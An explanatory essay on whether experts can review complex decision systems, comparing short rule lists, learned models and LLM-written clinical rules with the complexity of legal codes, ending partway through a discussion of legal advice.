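# Can human experts review complex AI decision rules?

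## What it means to review a set of decision rules

A decision rule pairs a condition with the outcome that follows when the condition holds, for example "if the applicant owes more than 60% of her credit limit, refuse the loan". A rule set is a collection of rules that together settle each case. Banks, tax offices, hospitals and benefits agencies use rule sets. People wrote many of these by hand, while others are learned models, whose rules a training procedure fitted to data.

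A mistake in a rule recurs in every case the rule covers, so it is worth having someone check the rules. Only a small group of experts has both the skill to understand a large rule system and the access to inspect it. People disagree about how many mistakes such a group can catch, partly because they use "review" to mean several different jobs.

### One loan decision, made three ways

Take a homeowner who applies for a line of credit secured on her house. To imitate the judgement of a loan officer, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, ran a rule-learning algorithm over the records of around 10,000 such applicants and replaced its thresholds with nearby round numbers. They ended up with two rules for approval. Rearranged into an ordered list, with the refusals spelled out, these come to four lines:

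1. If revolving debt (credit cards and the like) exceeds 60% of the credit limit, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if that debt is at most 40% of the limit and there has been no credit inquiry in the last two years, approve.
3. Otherwise, if more than 85% of the applicant's credit agreements have never been delinquent, her accounts are more than four years old on average, and she has had no delinquency in the last 12 months, approve.
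4. Otherwise, refuse.

Computer scientists call this a rule list. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) formally defines it as a sequence of "if t, then y" rules whose last condition is always true, which makes the last line the default. The first line that fits a case decides it. Suppose our applicant owes 50% of her limit, has a clean record, and has accounts that average three years old. Lines 1 and 2 do not apply, line 3 fails on the age of the accounts, and line 4 refuses her. A reviewer can see which fact decided the case, dispute the four-year threshold, and notice that the list leaves out income. The two rules predicted repayment correctly for 71% of applicants.

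*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) explains how a US statute also governs this decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender may not discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status or receipt of public assistance, and must give a rejected applicant specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to tell her that she fell short of a qualifying score. The Act lets lenders set their own thresholds, so it would not settle our applicant's case on its own. A reviewer can read the whole Act, but applying it also takes judgment. For example, the regulation's sample form lists 24 possible reasons, including "limited credit experience", and someone has to decide whether that phrase honestly describes accounts that are three years old.

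The third way is a neural network, which multiplies the facts about the applicant by fitted numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this over several layers. Reviewers outside the company may never see the weights. For example, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that Equifax's neural credit-scoring technology is proprietary. Reviewers with access would find a table of numbers, none of which is a reason for a decision.

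Such a table can sometimes be turned back into rules. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) starts with a toy network of 15 numbers that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe by colour and size. The first of its two hidden neurons (the units between input and output) computes 4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5, where each word stands for 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the sum is 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and zero or less for any other. The second neuron behaves the same way, and the whole network is equivalent to the rule "ripe if red and not small".

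That result does not hold once the network gets a little larger. Lal and Mithal trained a network with nine hidden neurons to predict from census records whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Going by the layer sizes they give, it has fewer than 300 fitted numbers. Their method produced 12,802 rules for the "yes" answer alone. Some of these are fragments of single rules, which the method splits because it takes the features in a fixed order. Only 553 of the rules covered anyone in the training data, and those 553 matched the network on 99.2% of test cases. That is still a lot to read for a network that is tiny by current standards.

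In practice, applicants tend to get a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of a complex model's output that someone produces after building the model. Chen and colleagues give the example of a consumer whose credit-score notice lists her low use of available credit as a strength and her small number of open accounts as a weakness. Both remarks may be true of the same formula, but she can't tell from them what to do because neither shows her the formula itself.

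### Too complex to inspect, or readable and strange

Selbst and Barocas separate two complaints that people often conflate. Rules are inscrutable when they are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot inspect them in practice. They are nonintuitive when a reader can follow them but cannot find a sensible explanation for why they hold. Secrecy and the need for special training are also obstacles, and both affect who counts as an expert, but Selbst and Barocas do not consider them unique to machine learning.

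Length is only one thing that makes rules hard to understand. Rules are easier to grasp when they involve few variables and when the output changes at a steady rate as an input rises, moves in only one direction, and makes no sudden jumps. Too many variables alone can make a model hard to understand. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) presents a loan-default model that is a single equation, a product of 42 features each raised to its own power. The whole equation is visible but still hard to read. The paper reduces it to a rule that uses seven features and keeps only whether each one raises or lowers the risk. Such a rule can still sort borrowers reasonably well while no longer reproducing the original model's ranking of them. If the lender keeps deciding by the equation and offers the short rule only as an explanation, a reviewer who reads the short rule is not reviewing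 the rule that makes the decisions.

The best example of a strange rule in Selbst and Barocas comes from a real credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and about a year and a half received 30, and the next group, up to about three and a half years, received 27. Applicants did not receive 39 points again until they had stayed seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas cite the system for its complexity, but the residence rule alone is short and easy to understand. It is unclear why somebody who moved in last month should be a better risk than somebody who has been settled for three years. There may be a sound statistical reason or a quirk in old data, and a reviewer can't tell which from the rule alone.

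A shorter or clearer description helps with inscrutable rules but not with nonintuitive ones. For nonintuitive rules, Selbst and Barocas want records of how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected. I think this is right, and it limits what reviewers can achieve by reading rules, since a reviewer who relies on her sense of what is plausible will accept a familiar-looking mistake and object to a strange but accurate pattern.

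### Four jobs called review

Checking one decision means asking whether the rules give this outcome for this applicant and which facts were responsible. Even for one decision, the responsible facts can be hard to identify. Taylor imagined a lender that adds up points for eight features. An applicant who falls one point short could truthfully be told that all eight were the principal reason for refusal, because one more point on any of them would have changed the result.

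Predicting the next decision is harder, because the reviewer has to work out what the rules will produce for a case she has not seen. A model's simulatability is how well a person can do this by hand, and researchers have measured it in experiments. Selbst and Barocas treat this ability as the minimum that understanding could require, and note that a person can have it without knowing why the model behaves as it does.

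Judging the whole system means deciding whether it is accurate, lawful and fair enough to use. This requires looking at many cases. A rejected loan applicant sees only her own notice, so she cannot tell how often the lender turns down people of her race or sex.

Finding the errors means locating the particular rules that are wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting mistakes, known as seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

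Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at another. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical model that predicts the risk of arm lymphedema, a chronic swelling, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 301 rules, of which only some apply to any one patient. The paper tests a method of summarising the model on ten invented patient profiles with seven rules each. A doctor could check all seven rules for one patient without error and learn nothing about the other 294.

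Being able to predict a rule's decisions does not reveal its errors either. Someone who has memorised the four-line loan list can predict everything it will produce, including for the 29% of applicants whose repayment it gets wrong. If a clerk had typed 16 instead of 60 in the first line, this person would apply 16 just as easily, and could notice the mistake only by comparing the list with something outside it. French tax officials translate the tax code into a computer program, which *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) notes may contain bugs and mistakes. A reviewer can look for these by comparing the program with the tax code clause by clause. A learned model has no original text to compare it with, so a reviewer can check it only against what later happened to the borrowers or patients and the reviewer's own knowledge of them.

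Reviewers can also judge a set of rules favourably as a whole when some of its rules are faulty. Umbrico and colleagues scored how much each risk factor matters across all 301 rules, and body mass index scored highest, in line with clinical knowledge. This offers limited reassurance, because the score reflects how often a factor appears in the rules and how many cases those rules cover. A faulty rule that lowered the predicted risk for heavier patients would therefore add to the importance of body mass index just as a correct one would.

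Besides extracting exact rules, Lal and Mithal trained a decision tree to imitate each network, a common kind of post-hoc explanation. On a dataset about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, the tree gave the same answer as the network on 95% of test cases, but on only 39% of the cases the network got wrong. A reviewer who studied that tree would understand the network well in general but would learn much less about its errors, which are what she most needs to know about. The shares reported for errors on this dataset are all multiples of one-thirteenth, which suggests that the network made only 13 errors there, so I would not rely on the 39%. The tree matched the network less well on its errors in all four datasets they tried, but on census income the drop was much smaller, from 95% to 86%.

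### How large the rule systems are

The examples so far run from four lines to thousands, but the range in actual use is wider. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using lists of at most five lines (one to four rules plus a default). *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) puts that code at roughly 3,500 pages. Language models are at the large end of the range. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) approximated parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, with up to 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept a person can recognise.

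| Rule system | Size | What a reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending list | 4 rules and a default | If-then lines |
| Lymphedema model (Umbrico and colleagues) | 301 rules | Combinations of numeric conditions |
| Network with nine hidden neurons (Lal and Mithal) | 12,802 rules | Combinations of feature values that give a "yes" |
| French tax code | About 3,500 pages | Legal text |
| Approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | Up to 30 million features | Labelled patterns of activity |

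These units are not interchangeable, since a page of tax law holds many rules and a feature is closer to a word in a rule than to a whole rule. Still, a rough comparison is possible. At one minute per item, a reviewer could read the lymphedema model within a working day, while the small network would take more than five working weeks and the 30 million features about 250 working years. These estimates cover only reading each item once, on its own. Rules also interact, and 301 rules make 45,150 pairs.

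The largest figure also needs caution because the features only approximate the model. Ameisen and colleagues report how often such an approximation predicts the same next word or word fragment as the original. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, their largest version, with 10 million features, agreed in 50% of cases. The test covered only predictions that the original got right without being very sure of them. However, only about a hundred features are active at any one point in a text, just as few of the 301 clinical rules apply to a given patient. Checking one decision can therefore stay manageable even when the whole system is too large to read.

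### Five views and three questions of fact

People who accept all of this still draw different conclusions. Some would keep rules for high-stakes decisions short enough to read. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that identify the highest-risk patients within the first few questions. Some would rely on trained specialists, as societies already do with legal codes that few citizens could read through. Others would leave the rules unread and judge a system by its outputs on chosen or sampled cases, which is called behavioural audit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs, want to give experts tools to inspect them. And some think that review cannot keep up, because the number of rules grows faster than any group's review capacity, the number of items it can examine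 in a given time at a stated depth.

Much of this depends on facts that researchers can check. The case for short rules is much weaker if people who can follow a set of rules do not find the errors in it. Relying on specialists assumes that experts who read the same complex rules mostly agree on what the rules mean. Every proposal that involves looking inside a deployed system depends on who can inspect it, since inspection takes both skill and the owner's permission.

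## The case for keeping rules short enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read instead of relying on post-hoc explanations of ones they can't. She defined a black box as a function that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or kept secret by its owner.

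Rudin counts models that add up separate effects as readable, so length is not her only criterion. But for tables of meaningful facts, such as a loan file or a patient's chart, she favours sparse models, which use few conditions. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and a reviewer needs to see how the conditions work together. Her argument is about high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around tasks like recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where one wrong answer does little harm.

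### Why Rudin rejects explanations

If an explanation matched a black box on every case, the owner could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. So an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box in one case in ten, and a reader who sees only the explanation can't tell which cases those are.

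An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that includes race can imitate the scores even if COMPAS never uses race. The formula is secret, so she does not claim to know whether it does.

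Rudin has two further complaints about COMPAS. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which a judge could see and allow for if the formula were public. It also takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. These complaints concern secrecy and length, and have little to do with machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as readable if its owner published it.

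*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose. The black box had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, and the predictors built from explanations came close to it. A readable model fitted directly to the outcomes had an AUC of 0.900. The explanations may be good enough for an organisation that wants a general picture of its model. They are less useful to a reviewer looking for mistakes, because a close match on average doesn't rule out the pattern Lal and Mithal found, in which the imitation was worst on the cases the network got wrong.

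### How a program learns a short list

Rudin writes the goal as a single number, which the program tries to make as small as possible:

score = (share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The penalty λ is the extra error one would accept to have one fewer rule. With a penalty of 0.001, each rule has to correct at least one case in every thousand to be worth including.

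Suppose the program compares two lists. The short one has three rules and gets 20% of cases wrong, so it scores 0.200 + 0.003 = 0.203. The long one has twenty rules and gets 18.5% wrong, so it scores 0.185 + 0.020 = 0.205. The program chooses the short list even though it makes 15 more errors per 1,000 cases, because the long list's 17 extra rules would have to prevent more than 17 errors to give it the better score.

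The data don't determine the penalty. The long list would win instead at any value below about 0.00088 (0.015 divided by 17). Someone therefore has to decide how many more errors to accept for a shorter list, and for bail or benefits that is a policy decision. The 15 errors were also counted on the training cases. The difference may shrink or disappear on new cases, because a long list can fit chance patterns in its training data.

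There are far too many possible lists to score them all. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), the algorithm that produced the five-line reoffending lists mentioned earlier, avoids scoring every list by proving that whole families of them can't be the best. Later rules in a list cannot correct mistakes made by earlier ones. If the first two rules already misclassify 20.2% of all cases, every list that begins with them scores at least 0.202 + 0.002 = 0.204. Once the program has found a list that scores 0.203, it can discard the entire family.

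CORELS found the best list for records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on the same county's data.

Scoring systems are another short form, and doctors have used them for decades. Each condition that holds adds or subtracts a few points, and the total corresponds to a risk. The RiskSLIM algorithm chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 and is penalized for each condition it uses. With only ten candidate conditions there are about 17 trillion ways to assign the points, which helps explain why one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a score by hand. One RiskSLIM score for reoffending has five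 conditions, each worth one point up or down. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for at least two prior arrests. Her total of two corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the standard example of a reader catching a dangerous rule. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

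The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain why the rule linked it to a lower risk of death. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

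The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected the asthma pattern, but they had no way to know what similar patterns the network had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, though it was less accurate. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia records. Such a model learns a separate effect for each feature, which people can view as a graph, and adds the effects up. Their model learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Because the effects are separate, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model, and Caruana and colleagues recommend this repair.

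This case is strong evidence for reading rules, because an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. New records from the same hospitals would also have shown asthmatics surviving more often, so the rule would have scored well on them. But the doctors caught the mistake because it contradicted something they already knew, and they could have missed one that looked familiar. The later model wasn't short either, with 46 single-feature effects and ten for pairs of features.

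### What short rules cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Her theoretical argument is that when data are limited, many different models predict nearly as well as the best one. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes one that a person can read. She offers this as a reason to expect good short models in many fields, but it does not guarantee one for any particular dataset.

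She also draws on her own projects. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models and correcting the faults this revealed in the data. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, and a readable additive model did just as well. Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022) go further in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, claiming that complex algorithms do worse than simple rules of thumb at predicting elections, profiling criminals and granting bail, and that big-data methods lack any theory of the behaviour they predict.

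Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable to short rules, though they are favourable to additive models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested heart screening based on survey answers from 88,413 people. An additive model scored 0.8430, and the best black-box model scored 0.8440.

*XNNTab* (2025) compares single decision trees with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees. It scores them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. The single trees scored lower on all seven datasets, by 0.015 to 0.19, with a median gap of 0.042. Even a single tree isn't necessarily short. Logistic regression scored 0.358 on one dataset where XGBoost scored 0.974, so simple formulas can do very badly on some tables.

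*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for short lists because it varies the amount of training data. The tasks were predicting outcomes in critical care and diagnosing depression from blood measurements. The test sets held equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, in which a language model writes the rules.

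| Task and training cases | CORELS rule list | Additive model | XGBoost | Rules by language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical care, 100 | 70.8% | 74.1% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| Critical care, 1,000 | 71.2% | 76.5% | 76.9% | 70.8% |
| Critical care, 3,000 | 71.3% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| Depression, 100 | 57.0% | 57.0% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| Depression, 1,000 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 63.3% | 58.3% |
| Depression, 3,000 | 59.8% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 56.1% |

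With 100 training cases, a rule list is almost as accurate as XGBoost. With 3,000, it is about four points behind on one task and seven on the other, because XGBoost mostly keeps improving after the list stops. Four points is 40 more errors per 1,000 cases, well above the 15 in the worked example. Many lenders and agencies have far more than 3,000 records, so they may face a larger gap, although Rudin's credit and reoffending examples show that complex models gain little over simple ones on some large datasets.

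The loss from using readable rules can also be limited to a minority of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that uses readable rules where it can. The rules settled 93.5% of the test kidneys, and the average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. Most of the increase came from kidneys that had only one of the system's two certifications. For kidneys with both, the rules added essentially no cost. A hospital could use readable rules for the clear cases and reserve its experts' time for the others.

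Short rules also take more effort to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models sparse took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts this but argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed decision.

She proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Based on the figures above, such a ban would apply often if additive models count as readable and much less often if only short lists do. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would be useful under either definition, since a regulator would learn how much accuracy, if any, a readable model would lose in each case. Theorists have also formally modelled when a cap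 on complexity is beneficial.

### Rules written by language models

In 2026 several groups used language models to write clinical rules. The appeal is that the hospital then runs only the rules, without the language model, so a reviewer who reads them has read everything that decides a case.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, have the model propose rules in a restricted form, such as a threshold, a ratio or a change over time. Conventional software then checks that each rule is well formed, tests it against patient data, removes redundant rules and limits the length of the checklist. One result predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It gives one point for each of four conditions and treats two points as high risk:

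- lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value
- lung function at or below 30% of the predicted value
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

A reader can work out that anyone at or below 30% meets both the second and third conditions, and so always counts as high risk. A lung specialist can then judge whether that is sensible. Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists did better than those from earlier methods for learning scores.

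Xu and colleagues have a language model write a short Python program. Its inputs include a statistical summary of the training data and a table of medical reasons and suggested thresholds that the model also writes. After each draft, the model is given some of the cases the program got wrong and some that the latest edit broke, and it makes a small revision. In one run, the first version caught about 95% of positive cases but correctly cleared only about 15% of negative ones. The researchers' software picked the tenth version, which was better balanced.

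Before keeping a version of the program, the software checks that it has the right name, valid syntax and no undefined terms, and that it loads. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not verify the medical reasoning, and they report no review by clinicians. The program has comments giving a medical reason for every branch, so it looks as if a doctor has approved it.

Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, did less checking still. They asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once each for a rule list, using records from a set of 303 patients, and tested the lists on the held-out fifth. Claude's rules were right 80.3% of the time and GPT-4o's 70.5%, against 90.2% for a random forest, another method that combines many trees. On 61 patients, those gaps amount to six and twelve people. The comparison is also flawed, because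 the researchers apparently did not score the rules and the learned models on the same patients or the same labels. The reported shares of sick patients detected fit a test set with 33 sick patients for the rules but 29 for the learned models.

A worse problem is that some of the rules are medically backwards. The paper uses 1 for heart disease and 0 for its absence. Under that code, if earlier lines haven't settled a patient's case, GPT-4o's list returns "no heart disease" when the heart trace shows a large ST depression, which usually points to poor blood supply to the heart. Among the remaining patients with certain kinds of chest pain, it returns "heart disease" for those under 56 and "no heart disease" for older ones. Claude's list also reverses ST depression. The cause is probably the data, since one widely copied version of this dataset uses 1 for healthy patients.

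Alaswad and colleagues write that the rules "align with medical intuition", but say they did not formally evaluate clinical validity. A cardiologist would probably have spotted the reversal in a minute or two. As with asthma, the short format made the mistake easy to find, but only for someone with medical training who read the list.

### Long lists, images and language

Models meant to be readable can grow too long to read. Xu and colleagues concede that their programs may become hard to read, maintain and validate as features multiply and interact. Rudin responds that much of this length is unnecessary. Older methods add conditions one at a time without searching for the best overall set, and may use 200 where five would work as well. She also points out that a large set of rules can still give a short reason for each case. As with the lymphedema model, that helps someone checking one decision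 but not someone judging the whole set. Even a short model may not be enough. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could follow a simple model were no better at catching its mistakes.

A rule can also be short and still mean nothing to its reader. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, look for rules among a neural network's internal variables, where a rule might be "if the third variable exceeds 0.52, predict severe disease". On the heart disease records, such rules reached an AUC of 0.98, but translating them into two conditions on ordinary clinical measurements lowered it to 0.72. Translation doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a large diabetes survey, the translated rules did better than both the internal ones and those learned directly from the measurements. But a doctor can evaluate only the translated version,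 which was much less accurate on the heart records.

Images are harder, because readers learn nothing from a rule about individual pixels, however few it uses. Rudin proposes a network that must compare parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with stored examples, then adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A reader can see which comparisons the network actually used to reach its answer, but not why it counts two patches as similar, because it also learned how to measure similarity.

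Rudin also cites a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of machine. She argues that a readable model would have exposed this. The network's developers noticed it anyway, so people sometimes find such errors without readable rules.

Her essay offers nothing comparable for language, and Xu and colleagues leave images and free text for later work. No known short list of rules can summarise a medical history or answer a claimant's letter. An agency that wants software for that work has to review it some other way or do without it.

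## The case for a specialist profession, as in law

Modern states already decide cases by rules that hardly anyone has read in full. Lawyers, judges and officials apply them to letters, medical histories and disputed facts, which no known short list of rules can handle. People who want trained specialists to review complex decision systems take law as their model. On this view, nobody has to understand a whole system, as long as each part has someone who knows it well and people harmed by a faulty rule can bring it to someone who can correct it. Boulet, Mazzega and Bourcier (2011), in *A Network Approach to the French System of Legal codes*, compare a legal system to a building that many craftsmen have worked on, none of whom can claim to be the architect with a complete and accurate picture of it.

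### How lawyers divide the work

Suppose the homeowner from the loan example lives in the United States and thinks that "limited credit experience" was not the lender's real reason. She needs a lawyer who handles consumer credit, but that lawyer need not know anything about fisheries or patents. The lawyer can find the relevant statute because federal statutes are arranged by subject. Bommarito and Katz (2010) explain in *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* that an office of the House of Representatives sorts the acts passed by Congress into the United States Code, which then had 49 titles. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is in Title 15, on commerce and trade. Citations in the text lead the lawyer to definitions and exceptions elsewhere.

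The statute may not settle the case, so the lawyer also looks for earlier rulings on similar facts. A higher court's ruling on what a phrase means binds the courts below it, so they don't have to decide the question again in each case. Citations help with this search too. Boulet and colleagues describe research that ranks US Supreme Court precedents by their place in the network of opinions that cite one another.

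The lender also has a lawyer, and each side has a strong incentive to look for weak points in the other's reading. The judge therefore hears objections she might not have thought of. The loser can appeal, and the higher court can examine the first judge's written reasons. If the courts agree that the statute produces a foolish result, Congress can amend the section responsible and leave the others unchanged.

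This arrangement saves effort because a single case involves only a small part of the law. But specialists concentrate on the provisions that people dispute, so a faulty provision that nobody disputes can stay in force for decades.

### How complex the law is

Researchers measure legal complexity by length, by nesting (how many levels of heading and sub-clause a reader has to go through) and by cross-references. Bommarito and Katz took three snapshots of the US Code:

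| Snapshot | Words | Average words per section | Citation links between sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 22,823,405 | 468 | 82,208 |
| November 2009 | 23,919,248 | 476 | 85,075 |
| March 2010 | 24,224,985 | 480 | 85,921 |

Someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could have finished the 2010 Code in about 40 weeks, then kept up with its net growth of about 2,700 words a day by reading for 11 minutes a day. But the Code leaves out the regulations that federal agencies write, which add a great deal. Crawford, in *The problem of complex legislation* (2024), cites an official Australian count of 18,878 statutes, regulations and other instruments in force, totaling 282,494 pages. Reading them at two minutes a page would take nearly five working years.

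Cross-references cause more trouble for a specialist than length does. Citations between sections of the US Code outnumber the links that tie each section to its chapter and title, of which there are just under 60,000. Many of these citations run across subjects, for instance from tax law to criminal law. The Code also has twelve kinds of division, from title down to subclause. Bommarito and Katz merged everything below the section into the section itself, so their counts don't show how deeply drafters have nested exceptions within a section.

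They also measured the variety of words in each section with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct word's share of the section's words. A section that repeats one word scores 0, and a section of 100 different words scores 6.6. The average in October 2008 was 5.9, lower than the 6.7 they report for the opening two paragraphs of their own paper. Scores rose over the three snapshots, which they take to imply growing legal complexity. Part of the rise may only reflect length, since the sections also grew, and longer passages have room for more different words.

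Boulet and colleagues studied 52 French legal codes, counting two as linked if either cited the other at least once. The code on the Legion of Honour had no links. Among the other 51, 531 pairs were linked, or 42% of all possible pairs, and the average code was linked to about 21 others. In the networks they used for comparison, such as collaborations between mathematicians, at most a few percent of possible pairs were linked. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because a whole code is a very large unit and a single citation is enough to make a link. Still, an expert on one French code will often have to consult others. The codes also fall into groups whose members cite one another heavily, including one on social matters and one on land and natural resources, roughly as one would expect specialists to divide them.

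Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, provide a recent attempt to reduce complexity to one number. They score Greek laws as follows, with a maximum of 10:

score = 3.0 + 0.6 × (hedging phrases such as "subject to") + 0.04 × (references to other statutes)

A law with five hedges and 50 references scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Antonakaki and Ioannidis chose the weights to spread the scores out and did not validate them, though counting hedges and references is reasonable, since every hedge adds a branch to follow and every reference sends the reader to another text. Their scale nominally starts at 1, but the formula can't produce a score below 3. Their count of references is more informative. In 1,660 documents of primary legislation from 2019 to 2025, they found 24,360 citation links among 3,964 laws.

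They also had a language model look for ambiguities in the 20 laws that the Greek parliament debated most in 2025. Of the ambiguities it found, it classed 45% as vague terms and 25% as matters left to later decisions by the executive. Experts had not yet checked these results. If they are roughly right, even a patient reader would often not find the rule in the statutes, because someone else still had to write or interpret it.

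These measures don't count mistakes. A high score means that reviewers have more work to do, but it doesn't mean the rules are worse, because a long statute may spell out what a short one leaves open to dispute.

### Must people be able to know the law?

In at least one case, a court has treated complexity as a legal defect in itself. France's Constitutional Council can review legislation before it takes effect. According to Boulet and colleagues, its decision of 29 December annulled Article 78 of the finance bill for 2006, which capped tax breaks, because the article had become too complex. The Council held that this complexity infringed Article 14 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which gives all citizens the right to see why public contributions are necessary. Because the right belongs to all citizens, a provision that a good tax lawyer can follow might still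 infringe it.

Legal theorists disagree about whether this is the right standard. Crawford defends the traditional view that legislation should be reasonably knowable, meaning that an average person could find it, navigate it and reasonably understand its effect with reasonable effort. Her standard allows for disagreement about meaning and for getting advice. She does not say exactly how much effort is reasonable or try to prove that any country falls short.

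Vincent Chiao, one of the scholars Crawford answers, accepts that there is now too much legislation for people to know in advance. He argues that the rule of law can survive this as long as people can contest how officials have applied the law to them. The expectation that disputes will expose the faults in a rule system relies on a similar assumption, and Crawford's objections apply to both.

Her first objection is about capacity. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions makes about 12 million social security decisions a year. In the year to March 2023, people in England and Wales lodged 2,490 applications for judicial review on all subjects. Even if every application had concerned benefits, that would be one for about every 4,800 decisions. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because tribunals and ombudsmen handle far more cases than the courts. Crawford acknowledges this but leaves open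 how much they add to real contestation, since many of them review a decision's merits rather than its lawfulness.

Disputes also miss certain kinds of error. A person who never hears of a benefit doesn't apply for it, so she has no refusal to challenge. A person who receives one is unlikely to complain, even if the official misread the rules in her favour. Few people will go to court over a permit to cut down a tree. The errors that come to light are mainly refusals that harmed somebody enough to be worth fighting. It is also unclear whether the rulings improve other decisions. Some studies found that judicial review led to better administration in particular settings, while others found no effect beyond the case itself. Some found that officials had merely learned to make their decisions "review proof".

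Crawford writes that people who can find out what the law allows only by going to court live under what Jeremy Bentham called dog law, in which the master waits for the dog to do something wrong and then beats it.

Edward Rubin argues that most modern statutes are instructions from the legislature to government bodies, and that citizens don't need to read them because the agencies can explain what matters through announcements, guidance and advice. Crawford thinks this is the best defence of complex legislation. She concedes that people can obey a law they learned about from an adviser, but has two reservations about advice.

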